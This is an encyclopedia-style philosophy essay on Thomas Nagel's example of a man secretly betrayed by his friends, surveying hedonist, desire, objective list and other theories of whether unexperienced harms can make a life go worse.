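# Nagel's betrayed man: can something harm you if you never experience it?

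## Nagel's example and the argument built on it

Well-being, or welfare, is how good a life is for the person who lives it, as distinct from how moral, admired or useful that life is. Philosophers disagree about whether it depends only on what the person experiences. In one of the standard examples, from the short essay *Death*, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel (1970) imagines a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, and whose acquaintances despise him but are polite to his face. The man never suffers as a result, but Nagel still regards this as a misfortune for him. If he is right, every theory on which only experience can make a life go well or badly is mistaken.

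Nagel uses the betrayed man in an essay on death to defend the common opinion that dying is bad for the person who dies. He assumes that nobody survives death in any form, so being dead has no unpleasant features. If death is bad, it must be bad because it takes away the life the person would otherwise have gone on living.

Nagel lists three objections to this view. The first is that nothing can be bad for a man unless he finds it unpleasant, so the mere absence of good things is not an evil if he does not mind it. The second is that death seems to harm no one at any time, because a dead person no longer exists. The third comes from the Roman poet Lucretius, who observed that the eternity before birth disturbs no one and inferred that the eternity after death should not either.

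Nagel uses the betrayed man to answer the objection about unpleasantness, which he restates as the common remark that what you don't know can't hurt you. He points out that anyone who uses this remark to show that death is harmless must also accept that secret betrayal is harmless and that an executor who ignores a dead man's will does him no injury. Nagel does not claim to have refuted the remark at this point, but he calls these consequences "drastic restrictions" and asks what assumptions about good and evil lead to them. *Death does not harm the one who dies*, a paper from the other side of the debate, agrees on what is at stake, since it holds that the view of death as a deprivation is plausible only if a person can be harmed without experiencing anything unpleasant.

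To see which theories the example threatens, we need some definitions. Something is intrinsically bad for a person if it is bad for them in itself, not only because of what it causes or prevents. Toothache is plausibly intrinsically bad, whereas a missed dental appointment is bad only because of the toothache that follows. Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is intrinsically good for a person and only pain or displeasure is intrinsically bad. It is one form of experientialism, also called the mental-state theory, which is the view that only experiences are intrinsically good or bad for a person. An experientialist who is not a hedonist might think the experience of understanding something difficult is intrinsically good even when it brings no pleasure.

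The experience requirement is the claim that a person's well-being can differ only if what their experiences are like also differs. Experientialists must accept it if they think the value of an experience depends on what it is like to have it. A single pair of lives that felt exactly the same but differed in well-being would therefore count against all who think this.

### Three claims in one slogan

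"What you don't know can't hurt you" can mean several things, and Nagel's example bears on them differently.

Taken literally, the slogan means that nothing harms a person who doesn't know about it. Hedonists have no reason to believe this. *The harm of death*, a set of lecture notes from a University of Maryland philosophy course, gives the case of a lawyer who defrauds someone of an inheritance that the victim knew nothing about. The victim never misses the money, but would have enjoyed what it could have bought. A hedonist concludes that the lawyer did harm, because the victim's life has a lower balance of pleasure over pain than it would have had without the fraud. On this view, the fraud is bad for the victim because of the pleasures it prevents, not intrinsically.

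Nagel words the objection in terms of unpleasantness, as the doubt whether anything can be bad for a man "without being positively unpleasant to him". The inheritance is a counterexample to this version too, since the victim's days contain no new pain and are only less enjoyable than they would have been. In *Death and the Value of Life* (1988), the philosopher Jeff McMahan gives the name "Narrow Experience Requirement" to a principle that combines noticing with unpleasantness: an event can be bad for a person only if the person experiences it as bad.

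A third claim is that a harm must make some difference to the victim's experience, whether by adding pain or by preventing pleasure. The victim need not be able to trace the difference to its cause. This claim, which McMahan calls the Wide Experience Requirement, is more modest and much harder to refute. It is close to the experience requirement defined above, but applies to single events instead of whole lives. The stolen inheritance satisfies it. Death does too, because it deprives the person of experiences they would otherwise have had, even though no one experiences being dead.

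McMahan points out that a philosopher has to reject only the Narrow Requirement to hold that death is bad for the one who dies. A hedonist can agree with Nagel that death is an evil, on the ground that it cuts off future pleasures. If Nagel is right about the betrayed man, the example therefore proves more than Nagel needs for his essay on death. The man would be the victim of an unexperienced harm, meaning something bad for a person that makes no difference to that person's experience at any time.

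Even a fairly strict awareness condition allows for harms that a person never experiences. Suppose friendship is good for a man only if he is aware of it. Then a man who knows his friends are loyal has a good that the betrayed man lacks, because the betrayed man only believes his friends are loyal. The first man can therefore be better off even if the two feel exactly alike.

### Tightening the example

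As Nagel words it, the example is not quite a counterexample to the experience requirement. Nagel stipulates only that the man "does not suffer as a result", and people can lose a good deal without suffering. Friends who secretly despise the man may leave him out of a holiday he would have loved, or fail to mention him when a job comes up. Their politeness may be a little less warm than real affection. The hedonist can explain why the man deserves pity in all these cases in the same way as with the inheritance.

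The test has to remove these differences, so it compares two versions of the man's life. His friends are loyal in one and betray him in the other, but everything he sees, hears, feels and thinks is the same in both from birth to death, and he never suspects a betrayal. The friends who betray him would have to be remarkable actors, but the story contains no contradiction. If the man's life is worse for him in the version with the betrayal, the experience requirement is false.

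Other cases require less pretence. In *Harm and Self-Interest* (1977), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg imagines someone spreading a libel about him among hundreds of people in a remote part of the country. Feinberg never learns of it and never meets the people who now hold him in contempt. It is easy to believe that his experience would have been the same without the libel, because they are too far away to affect it.

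Risk and wrongdoing can also distort a reader's judgement. The Maryland lecture notes discuss a husband who never learns that his wife is unfaithful. They point out that he is at risk of finding out for as long as he lives, so pity for him might be pity for someone in danger. The notes propose looking at the marriage after he has died happy, when he can no longer find out. In Nagel's example, the friends wrong the man, and a reader can easily slide from thinking that they wronged him to thinking that his life went worse.

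McMahan describes a case with no wrongdoer. While a man is on holiday on a remote island, his life's work collapses at home on a Friday. The news cannot reach him before Monday, and on Sunday a shark kills him. If the collapse was a misfortune for him, it was one that involved no betrayal. Nor did it deprive him of later pleasures, since he would have died on Sunday even if his work had survived.

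McMahan also retells the case of secret ridicule, adding that the victims long for love and admiration and believe that they have them. Nagel does not say what the betrayed man wants. A reader who finds it obvious that the man is worse off may be assuming that he cares about having real friends, and a theory that makes harm depend on desire will need that assumption.

This tightened version of the case gives a short argument. The two lives feel the same to the man, but the betrayed life is worse for him, so well-being can differ even when experience does not. The weak point is the premise that the betrayed life is worse. The argument gives no reason to reconsider to someone who thinks the two lives are equally good for the man.

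### The order of explanation

Nagel also argues from the case of a man who finds out. He holds that people suffer when they learn of betrayal, deception or ridicule because these things are bad. He expects the hedonist to reverse this explanation and say that they are bad because people suffer when they learn of them.

The best-known statement of that reply appears only in the revised version of Nagel's paper. In the original, which *Noûs* printed in 1970, Nagel asks what our ideas of value would have to be like to treat betrayal as bad directly, and notes only in a parenthesis that such an account would explain why discovering such things causes suffering. He expands the parenthesis into two sentences in the revised text, where he says that an account of this kind might explain the suffering "in a way that makes it reasonable". On what he calls the natural view, "the discovery of betrayal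 makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed", and the hedonist reverses that explanation.

An expanded version of the essay was in print by 1971. Feinberg cites it from *Moral Problems*, an anthology that James Rachels edited that year. The citation does not show whether the expanded version already included the sentence about discovery. That sentence appears in the version in Nagel's collection *Mortal Questions* (1979), so 1979 is the safe date for it. Copies on the internet have confused the dating. One on a University of Colorado server has the date 1970 above the revised text. It is also missing some words, so Nagel appears to place much of a man's life outside the boundaries of his life.

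Nagel does not set the argument out formally. Written in steps, and with the gaps filled in, it runs:

1. A man who discovers that his friends have betrayed him is unhappy about it on his own account, and his unhappiness is reasonable.
2. It is reasonable to be unhappy about something on one's own account only if that thing is bad for one.
3. What the man is unhappy about is the betrayal, and the betrayal took place before he discovered it.
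4. So the betrayal was bad for him apart from the unhappiness that its discovery caused.
5. A betrayal that he never discovers can be exactly like this one in everything except the discovery and its effects.
6. So a betrayal that he never discovers is bad for him as well.

The revised text supplies the ideas that the unhappiness is reasonable and that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad. The last two steps are needed to apply the argument to the man in the example, who never learns of the betrayal.

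The argument depends heavily on the word "reasonable". Without it, the hedonist can explain the suffering well enough. A man with a phobia of moths is wretched whenever he finds one in his bedroom, but the moth did him no harm before he saw it, and his phobia explains his misery. A hedonist could treat distress at betrayal as the same sort of psychological fact, that people happen to be made or brought up in such a way that this news hurts them. The parenthesis of 1970, which mentions only that discovery causes suffering, provides no good answer to that. The revised version does, because most people think that the betrayed man has a reason for his distress and that the man with the phobia does not. McMahan treats this as a general problem for both Experience Requirements, which make it hard to explain how happiness and unhappiness can be rational or irrational, appropriate or inappropriate.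 He considers the objection as damaging as the examples of secret ridicule.

Feinberg makes a parallel point about good fortune. When people get what they want, they are often pleased because they think they have got it. Feinberg argues that this pleasure could never arise if they valued what they wanted only as a means to it. This is good evidence that people care about more than their own states of mind, but weaker evidence about well-being, since people also care about things that do not make their own lives go better.

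Step 2 has the same gap, and hedonists resist the argument there by looking for some other ground on which the distress could be reasonable. Nagel does not argue for the step. He appeals to "the natural view" and says only that a direct account "might" have the advantage of explaining the distress. But the argument does address readers who were unmoved by the pair of lives, because it starts from a reaction that almost everyone shares and thinks justified, rather than from a judgement about a man who feels nothing.

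### A person with a history

If betrayal is directly bad for a man, its badness cannot lie in his condition at any particular moment, since that condition may be excellent. In his positive proposal, Nagel tries to say where it lies instead.

Some goods and evils, including some pleasures and pains, depend only on a person's condition at the time. An observer who knew everything about a man's condition at noon would know whether he was in pain, but not whether he had deteriorated, because that depends on what he used to be. Nagel therefore suggests that the subject of most good and ill fortune is "a person identified by his history and his possibilities", not just by his state at the moment.

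Nagel illustrates the part about history with a man who wastes his life cheerfully looking for a way to communicate with asparagus plants. Any single afternoon of this may be delightful, and the waste is visible only when one considers his life as a whole. The example challenges hedonism, since the man may be as cheerful as anyone alive. It does little to challenge the experience requirement, because a person who had spent those years on something worthwhile would have had different experiences.

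Nagel illustrates the part about possibilities with a longer example. An intelligent adult suffers a brain injury that leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies the few desires he still has, and he is free from care. Nagel observes that most people would call this a severe misfortune, chiefly for the man himself. Yet he does not mind it, and nobody pitied him when he was in the same condition at three months old. The misfortune must then lie in the contrast between what he is and what he could have been, whereas a baby in the same state has lost nothing.

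This is a strong case against the claim that harms must be unpleasant. Like death, however, it satisfies the Wide Experience Requirement, because the injury deprives the man of all the experiences of an adult life, including pleasures that a hedonist can count as his loss. There is also a question about who the victim is. Nagel admits to some doubt about whether the intelligent adult still exists after the injury. The Maryland lecture notes go further and suggest that the injury may be the equivalent of death for him, in which case the contented creature in the custodian's care is someone else.

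Explaining the betrayed man's misfortune requires one more idea, because his mind is intact and he has lost no experiences. Nagel holds that some goods and evils are "irreducibly relational", meaning that they consist in a person's relation to circumstances that may lie outside him in space or time. His friends' contempt exists in their minds and conversation, but it is still contempt for him. Nagel concludes that what happens to a man is not limited to what happens in his body and mind, and names deception, contempt and betrayal as misfortunes that regularly extend beyond them. He then applies the idea across time, to promises made at a deathbed.

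In a footnote to the revised text, Nagel notes that Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV, though there is no good answer to when he was. The two men were never alive at the same time, yet the relation is a fact about each of them. Nagel's point is that a misfortune can likewise belong to a definite person, who lived at definite times and places, without itself having a definite time or place.

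That shows how an unexperienced harm could be possible. It does not show which relations are harmful, and plainly most are not. It was no misfortune for Louis XIV, for example, that Lincoln would be taller. Nagel says only briefly how to tell which are. A man is open to good and evil because he can suffer and enjoy, but just as much because he has hopes that may or may not come true and possibilities that he may or may not realise. If the betrayed man hoped for loyal friends, his hope has failed without his knowing it. If he never cared whether they were loyal, only an unrealised possibility is left, and Nagel accepts that some unrealised possibilities are not misfortunes, just as blindness is not a misfortune for a mole.

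## Theories on which the betrayed man is harmed

Nagel suggests that a man can be unfortunate because one of his hopes has failed without his knowing it. Desire theories generalize this idea. On these theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, or get certain of the things they want. Getting what they want requires only that the world be the way they want it to be, not that they feel satisfied, so a person can fail to get what they want and never notice.

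### A desire about his own life

The version that fits the betrayed man best is Derek Parfit's Success Theory, which he presents in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit contrasts it with Preference-Hedonism, on which one experience is better for someone than another if that person prefers it. The two theories differ only in which preferences count. A Preference-Hedonist counts preferences about those features of a life that the person can detect by introspection, whereas a Success Theorist counts all of a person's preferences about his own life.

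Parfit supposes that he strongly wants other people not to deceive him. If they deceive him and he never suspects it, a Preference-Hedonist sees no loss, because his state of mind is the same either way. A Success Theorist concludes that his life is worse, because a strong desire about his own life is unfulfilled. Success Theory likewise implies that Nagel's man is harmed if he wants his friends to like him and not to laugh at him behind his back. The harm is that his life differs from the one he wants, which is true even before he finds out, though finding out would add pain.

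Parfit limits the theory to desires about one's own life. To show why, he imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit's knowing. Without the limit, the theory implies that this recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he finds implausible. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, quotes a more extreme case from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who imagines hoping that the number of atoms in the universe is prime. If the number is prime, it is absurd to think that Kagan is better off for it.

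It is harder to say exactly which desires the limit excludes. Someone might want a life in which all his desires come true, and then the stranger's fate would count again. Parfit answers that such a desire is not really about the person's own life. He compares it to a change in name only. When Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has happened to Confucius.

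A sceptic could say the same about contempt that stays in other people's heads. The Success Theorist has a good answer in the case of the friends, because the man spends his evenings with them and confides in them, and their loyalty determines whether the friendship is real. Feinberg's libel is more difficult because the people who believe it play no part in the victim's life, so the theorist has to decide whether his reputation among distant strangers is part of his life. Heathwood thinks it is a mistake to count only desires about one's own life, even if that limit can be made precise, because many other desires are important too. He prefers to count only desires that the person believes are fulfilled, and on that view the false friends do not harm the man.

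The man must also want his friends' loyalty for its own sake. If he wants loyal friends only because disloyal ones tend to be poor company, and his false friends are excellent company, he has lost nothing that counts. Parfit also prefers to count "global" desires, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Otherwise, he argues, one could improve people's lives by addicting them to a harmless drug and giving them an ample supply, since they would fulfil a very strong desire every morning. The desire for true friends is plausibly global, so the betrayed man cannot make up for its failure by fulfilling many small desires, such as the desire for another drink.

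On a desire theory, the betrayal can harm the man even if he has never thought about loyalty. Parfit's Success Theorist also considers what people would prefer if they knew the relevant facts, and most people would prefer not to have friends who despise them. But if a man wants only to feel liked, and would not mind the betrayal even if he knew about it, the desire theorist has to agree with the hedonist that he is not worse off.

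### Betrayal as bad in itself

Some readers think that even the indifferent man has suffered a misfortune. Objective list theories can support this view, because they count some things as good or bad for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Parfit suggests that the bad things might include being betrayed, manipulated, slandered and deceived. The false friends do at least two of these things to Nagel's man, so on this view his life is worse for him whatever he wants or feels.

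What the harm consists in depends on what is on the list. Brad Hooker describes a theory that counts pleasure, friendship, knowledge of important matters, significant achievement and autonomy as benefits. The betrayed man lacks two of these goods that he thinks he has, friendship and knowledge of how things stand with his friends. That makes him comparable to a hermit who is equally cheerful and equally ignorant of important matters. Many people would think the betrayed man worse off than the hermit, and to support them a theorist needs to list betrayal itself as an evil, as Parfit's example does. The theorist also needs to list libel as an evil, because Feinberg loses no friendship through the libel.

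Objective list theories are usually criticized for what they imply about people who don't care about the things on the list. Heathwood points out that if only the list matters, a person could hate everything about his life and still have a good one. Parfit suggests a compromise, on which a good life requires both engaging in worthwhile things and strongly wanting to. On this view, pleasure in worthless things has no value, and neither do knowledge and love without enjoyment. This explains what the betrayed man is missing, since he has the pleasure of friendship without the friendship. It explains less well how the betrayal could be bad for him beyond the lack of that good.

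### Whether the desire or the harm comes first

The Success Theory and the objective list theory may agree about nearly every actual case, since nearly everyone wants what is on the list. Parfit insists that they are still different theories because they explain the same verdicts in opposite ways. A Success Theorist thinks that deception harms people only if, and because, they do not want to be deceived, while an objective list theorist thinks that people object to deception because it harms them.

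Nagel complained that hedonists reverse the natural order of explanation, and desire theorists seem to face a similar problem. One could object that the man wants loyal friends because it is bad to have false ones, whereas desire theorists say that having false friends is bad for him because he wants loyal ones.

T. M. Scanlon gives a general argument of this kind in *The Status of Well-Being* (1996). He holds that a desire hardly ever provides a reason for getting its object, and that the reasons come from whatever makes the object desirable. Suppose he would strongly want to learn French if he fully appreciated what it would be like to speak it well. He would then have a reason to learn it, but the reason would be the enjoyment and other benefits of speaking French, and his desire would merely be a response to them.

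A desire theorist can point out that Nagel's argument does not refute desire theories. It concerns a man who learns of a betrayal and is reasonably unhappy about something that happened earlier. The desire theorist can identify that earlier thing as his friends' failure to be loyal when he wanted them to be. The hedonist cannot give a similar explanation, because on hedonism a betrayal that had no effect on the man's experience did him no harm before he heard of it. Nagel's argument would count against desire theories only with the added premise that wanting loyal friends is reasonable only if disloyal friends would be bad for the man whether or not he wanted loyal ones.

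The best reply rejects that addition. A man can want his friends to be loyal for reasons other than his own good. He is fond of them, and he thinks that people who trust each other ought to deserve that trust. The desire theorist still needs to explain why their loyalty affects *his* well-being when the loyalty of other people's friends does not, and can say that the man cares about his own friends' loyalty.

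Despite his criticism, Scanlon comes close to this position. He replaces desires with "rational aims", which are aims that a person has and has no good reason to give up. Nobody can pursue everything worthwhile, so it matters which things a person has made his own, and success in those improves his life. Someone can have the aim of being a good son without ever deciding to adopt it, and most people aim in the same way to be a real friend and to have real friends.

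The reply concedes that friendship is worth wanting for reasons that do not come from the desire. A theorist who thinks that all the value comes from desire cannot concede this. Parfit uses an example from the philosopher John Rawls, in which a man wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass in different lawns. On this theorist's view, the betrayed man has no better ground for distress than the grass-counter has when he loses count, provided that they care equally. Nagel's appeal to what is reasonable does count against such a theory.

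### Happiness that rests on a mistake

Other philosophers want to keep happiness at the centre of well-being and still count the betrayed man as worse off. The best-known proposal is Wayne Sumner's, from his book *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). It fits badly into Parfit's three kinds of theory. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) cites Valerie Tiberius for the view that Parfit's classification leaves out theories based on life satisfaction.

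For Sumner, welfare is authentic happiness. Happiness involves both feeling good and judging one's life to be good, and it is authentic only if it is informed and autonomous. The autonomy condition deals with people who have learned to expect little through indoctrination or exploitation, while the information condition deals with the betrayed man. He approves of a life with loyal friends, which he does not have. The harm is that his happiness is not a response to his real circumstances.

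Sumner leaves it to the person to decide how much the truth matters. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, illustrates this with a version of Kagan's example. A businessman dies believing that he has everything he wanted. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him so that they could borrow the car, and the community pretended to respect him because of his donations. His business partner has been embezzling, and the company will soon go bankrupt. If the businessman had learned all this, he might have called his life a farce. Or he might have said that they cheated him but his life was great anyway, in which case, on Sumner's view, he would have been as well off as he thought.

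Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, points out an asymmetry in Sumner's theory. A person can be worse off than he thinks, because his happiness may rest on a mistake, but he cannot be better off than he thinks, because happiness is necessary for a good life and people know whether they are happy. Sumner says he is restoring an experience requirement, by which he means that a good life must contain certain experiences. He does not accept the requirement that Nagel's example challenges, that two lives which feel the same must be equally good.

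Petersen doubts that the businessman example supports the information condition. Drawing on the philosopher Fred Feldman, he suggests that readers fail to imagine the case properly. In real life people are not such good actors, so the man would probably find out and be wretched. Readers may be reacting to that outcome instead of the life in the example. This is a fair warning, but it gives no reason to think that the deceived life is as good as the undeceived one when both are imagined correctly.

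Petersen also observes that the story leaves open whether the businessman wants to know the truth. If he would rather not know, to protect his happiness, Petersen expects fewer people to deny that his life contained welfare. But wanting not to hear about something is different from not minding whether it happens. A patient may ask a doctor not to reveal the prognosis and still want very much not to be dying.

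Another of Petersen's cases applies the information condition to misery. A man points a toy gun at you, counts to ten and walks away. Because your terror rested on the false belief that the gun was real, Petersen argues, Sumner cannot say that you were badly off during the count, though it seems plain that you were. The objection assumes that Sumner discounts misery based on a false belief, just as he discounts happiness based on one. On Hawkins's reading, ignorance can only lower a person's welfare below what he takes it to be, so you were at least as badly off as you felt.

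Petersen is more persuasive about how much a mistaken belief should reduce the value of happiness. He imagines that you have time to visit only one of two dying acquaintances. The first would be very happy to see you, because he wrongly believes you like him. The second knows you don't like him, and would enjoy the visit a little. If the first man's happiness adds nothing to his welfare, and only welfare matters morally, you need to consider only the second man. Sumner could avoid this conclusion by giving uninformed happiness a reduced value, a possibility he mentions, but he would have to stop treating information as strictly necessary for welfare. That also seems the better view of Nagel's man, whose pleasant evenings were worth something to him, but less than the same evenings with people who liked him.

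### Loyal friends, and knowing that they are loyal

The betrayed man differs from a man with true friends in two ways. His friends are false, and he does not know it. Hawkins argues that philosophers have tended to conflate the corresponding explanations of the harm. On some theories, it is good for a man that his friends are loyal, whether or not he knows it. On others, it is good for him to know the facts, or at least to have true beliefs about them. Knowledge depends partly on how the world is, so two people can differ in what they know even if their experiences are exactly alike.

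Hawkins separates the two with four lives that differ only in whether someone's desire is satisfied and whether the person knows it. For the betrayed man, let the desire be for loyal friends. Suppose he is content whenever he believes they are loyal, and equally unhappy whenever he believes they despise him. Hawkins ranks her lives for a desire theory and for a theory on which only knowledge matters, and one can also rank them for the other theories. In the table, the desire theory covers only the desire for loyal friends, and the objective list consists of loyal friends, knowledge and happiness.

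| | Hedonism | Desire theory | Knowledge theory | Objective list | Sumner's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Life 1:** false friends, and he knows | worse | worse | better | knowledge only | as bad as it feels |
| **Life 2:** loyal friends, and he knows | better | better | better | all three goods | as good as it feels |
| **Life 3:** false friends, and he never knows | better | worse | worse | happiness only | worse than it feels, if he would mind the truth |
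| **Life 4:** loyal friends, and he never knows | worse | better | worse | loyal friends only | no better than it feels |

If two lives have the same entry in the column for hedonism, desire or knowledge, they are equally good on that theory. Nagel's man has Life 3. Every theory except hedonism can rank Life 3 below Life 2, so his example counts against experientialism but doesn't show what should replace it.

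The theories differ on whether he would benefit from being told the truth, which would move him from Life 3 to Life 1. For the hedonist, telling him can only hurt him. For someone who values only knowledge, it is an improvement. The desire theorist thinks it leaves the original harm unchanged. On an objective list theory, he gains one good and loses another, so whether he is better off depends on how much each is worth.

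Nagel's argument from discovery supports the view that the betrayal itself harms the man, rather than his ignorance of it. A man who learns that his friends have been ridiculing him may resent that they hid it from him, but he mostly minds the ridicule. If ignorance had been his only misfortune, the discovery would have ended it. A theory can still count both as harms, and Hawkins expects that many plausible theories will.

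### The experience machine and the comparison of lives

Four years after Nagel's essay, the philosopher Robert Nozick published a more famous example in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they desired. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asked whether his readers would plug in for life, and he was confident that they would not.

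Hawkins reconstructs the argument this way: if experientialism were true, most people would want to plug into the experience machine; most people do not want to, so experientialism is false. But people can refuse for reasons unrelated to their own well-being. They may worry that the machine will break down, or feel that they have duties to others. Hawkins would refuse because she would never learn what became of the people she loves, and she is fairly sure that she would want to know this even if knowing were not good for her. To set such motives aside, one would first have to settle which desires are self-interested, and that requires the theory of well-being in dispute.

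Experiments support this suspicion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of participants in a study by Dan Weijers refused to plug in. But when Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in a machine, as few as 13% chose to leave it for reality. A general preference for leaving things as they are would explain both results. Hawkins adds that what De Brigard told participants about life outside affected their answers. In any case, she argues, a willingness to stay would show only that people do not consider life in the machine terrible, whereas experientialism implies that it is the best life available.

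In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, a defence of hedonism, Roger Crisp (2006) compares two lives instead of asking whether we would choose to enter a machine. One life is rich and successful, and the other feels exactly the same from the inside but takes place in a machine. He asks whether they are equally good. Hawkins makes the same kind of comparison using twins. Molly lives happily in the real world until she is 100. Scientists put her sister Polly into a machine soon after birth, and Polly's experiences match Molly's moment for moment until she dies content. An experientialist has to say that the twins' lives are equally good.

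Nobody in this story makes a decision, so attachment to the present and duties to others cannot distort one. Both lives are over, so the reader need not fear a breakdown. Because the experiences are the same, the reader does not have to weigh reality against more pleasure. Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, also argues for comparing lives directly. According to Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, he argues that the person outside the machine has the higher welfare, that this could not be so if hedonism were true, and that hedonism is therefore false. Lin regards this as some reason to reject hedonism, though not a decisive one.

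Nagel's example already has nearly this form. He describes a man who has false friends and asks whether that is a misfortune for him, not whether anyone would choose it. The tightened version adds the missing second life. Scanlon makes nearly the same comparison, between a man whose supposed friends are "artful deceivers" and one who is similarly happy with true friends. Kagan's businessman could also be compared with a luckier man, but he is deceived about his marriage, his friends and his achievements, so the comparison would not show which of them matters. Nagel's case isolates friendship and needs no imaginary technology.

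Nagel's case is also less vulnerable to one objection to the twins example. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that people prefer the life outside the machine on moral grounds, since only that life contributes anything to the world. Nagel's man can do just as much good with false friends as with true ones. The moral difference lies in how the friends behave, and a reader can separate their wrongdoing from the question of how well his life went.

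Weijers and Nicholls's "freebie problem" affects both comparisons. When two lives contain the same pleasure, anyone with any doubt about hedonism should choose the one with the real friends or the real world, because they give up no pleasure by doing so. More than 90% of participants in a study by Richard Rowland said that a stranger should choose the life in touch with reality, but he did not let them call the two lives equally good. The problem is less serious if one asks which life was better for the person and allows a tie. A hedonist with some doubts might choose the life with loyal friends in case hedonism is false, but still judge that the betrayed man's life went just as well.

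## Theories on which he is not harmed, and their answers to Nagel

Readers who think the betrayed man's life went just as well as a life with loyal friends have to explain why so many others disagree. But they also have an intuition of their own, which Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, describes as the feeling that something with no effect on a person's experiences does not "touch" or "get to" that person in the way a harm must. On this view, friends who mock a man in another room and greet him warmly when he comes in have not harmed him.

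The intuition supports what McMahan calls the Wide Experience Requirement, that a harm must make some difference to the victim's experience. By "harming someone", Bramble means making her life as a whole worse for her in some respect than it would otherwise have been. He knows that many philosophers do not share his intuition, and he supports the requirement with a separate argument about events after death.

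### The betrayal in numbers

Invented numbers make the hedonist's position easier to see. Suppose there are three versions of a man's life. In the first his friends are loyal, in the second they betray him secretly, and in the third they betray him and he finds out, which destroys a quarter of his lifetime happiness. The hedonist counts only happiness, worth 100 if nothing spoils it. The desire theorist counts two desires, one for a happy life, worth 60 if completely fulfilled, and one for loyal friends, worth 40.

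| | Loyal friends | Hidden betrayal | Revealed betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hedonism** | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| **Desire theory** | 100 | 60 | 45 |
| **Desire theory that counts what he believes** | 100 | 100 | 45 |

The theories use different scales, so their numbers can be compared only along a row. For the hedonist, the man loses nothing until he hears about the betrayal, and then he loses 25. The friends are still partly responsible for that loss, since without them there would have been no bad news. For the ordinary desire theorist, the man has already lost 40 by the time he hears, and he loses another 15 when he does.

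The last row follows Heathwood's version, on which the man gets all 40 points for loyal friends as long as he believes he has them. If a theory instead requires that the friends be loyal and that the man know it, the scores match those of the ordinary desire theory, because nobody can know that false friends are loyal. Bramble points out that Heathwood is both a hedonist and a desire theorist, because he explains pleasure in terms of desire.

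### Wronged but not harmed

Hedonists can agree that the friends behaved terribly and wronged this man in particular, but they deny that wronging someone always makes that person's life go worse. Jernberg, in *Must harms be experienced to be harmful?*, an episode of a podcast on the philosophy of death, asks how the friends could wrong the man without harming him in some way. But it is possible to wrong someone without harming them. Suppose a friend promises to drive you to the airport and then stays in bed because she can't be bothered. You miss your plane, and it crashes. She broke a promise and owes you an apology, although you are far better off than if she had kept it.

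Defenders of unexperienced harm sometimes infer, without argument, that a person who was wronged was also harmed. Fischer (2009), in *Our Stories*, borrows Nozick's case of a hidden camera that beams everything in your bedroom to cinemas in Outer Mongolia, with no consequences for you. Nozick holds that whoever installed it has wronged you by violating your right to privacy. Fischer agrees, and concludes that a bad thing has happened to you. A hedonist can accept that the camera violates your rights and still ask why it makes your life worse.

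People can seem unfortunate in this way even when nobody has wronged them, which is a difficulty for the hedonist. In McMahan's case, a man's life's work collapses two days before a shark kills him, and nobody has wronged him. Nagel's case can be changed in a similar way. Suppose the man's friends find him dull, and invite him every week for thirty years because they feel sorry for him. They never mock him or break a confidence. It would be harsh to accuse them of wronging him, and they may even deserve some credit. But a mother who wanted the best for her son would hope that somebody actually liked him, and the hedonist has to explain that hope without appealing to wrongdoing.

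### A betrayal that he could not discover

One explanation, which also came up in the case of the unfaithful wife, is that readers keep reacting to the usual risks of betrayal even when a story rules them out.

In *How to Be Dead and Not Care*, Rosenbaum (1986) defends the ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus, who taught that death is nothing to us. He argues for a weaker principle than the experience requirement, on which a state of affairs is bad for someone only if the person *can* experience it at some time. So a dreadful performance of a Mozart symphony cannot be bad for someone who has never been able to hear. Nagel's man is no counterexample to this principle, because he could have found out about the betrayal. Rosenbaum can therefore grant that things people do not consciously experience may hurt them, and still deny that being dead does.

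In a 1997 paper, Fischer changed Nagel's story to remove the possibility of discovery. The friends are afraid that the man will learn of the betrayal, so they arrange for someone called White to watch him. If a friend decides to confess, or the man starts to investigate, White will stop them. Nobody does either, so White never acts. The device comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used similar bystanders to argue that people can be responsible for what they do even when they could not have done otherwise. Everything that actually happens to the man is the same as in Nagel's story, so Fischer argues that if the betrayal harms him there, it also harms him here, where he cannot discover it.

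Someone who agrees with Rosenbaum might object that discovery is still possible in the sense that it involves no contradiction. Fischer replies that this sense is too broad to be useful. A patient correctly diagnosed as permanently comatose could also have unpleasant experiences in that sense, since a miraculous recovery involves no contradiction either.

David Suits, a defender of the Epicurean view, replied in 2001. He called the example fanciful because nobody can ever know that a precaution against harm will succeed. He also asked how a secret betrayal that can have no bad effects differs from no betrayal at all, and argued that if White is so clever, he could save himself trouble by preventing the betrayal. Suits compared the case to firing a gun, which is no longer incautious once precautions make it impossible to hit anyone. Similarly, the word "betrayal" leads people to expect harmful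 consequences, and if Suits were certain that none could follow, he would say that no betrayal had occurred.

Fischer answered in 2006 that a thought experiment only has to be conceivable, and that White can have godlike foreknowledge. He also distinguished a story in which the friends betray the man from one in which White prevents them from doing so. Both answers seem right. Suits's claim about the word is also hard to believe, because a spy who sends his country's secrets to an enemy that never opens the envelope has still betrayed his country. In another of Fischer's cases, which doesn't involve White, your spouse and your best friend betray you on a space colony orbiting Mars, and a tidal wave kills you on Earth before light from Mars can reach you. This case doesn't depend on any precaution succeeding, because no signal could reach you in time.

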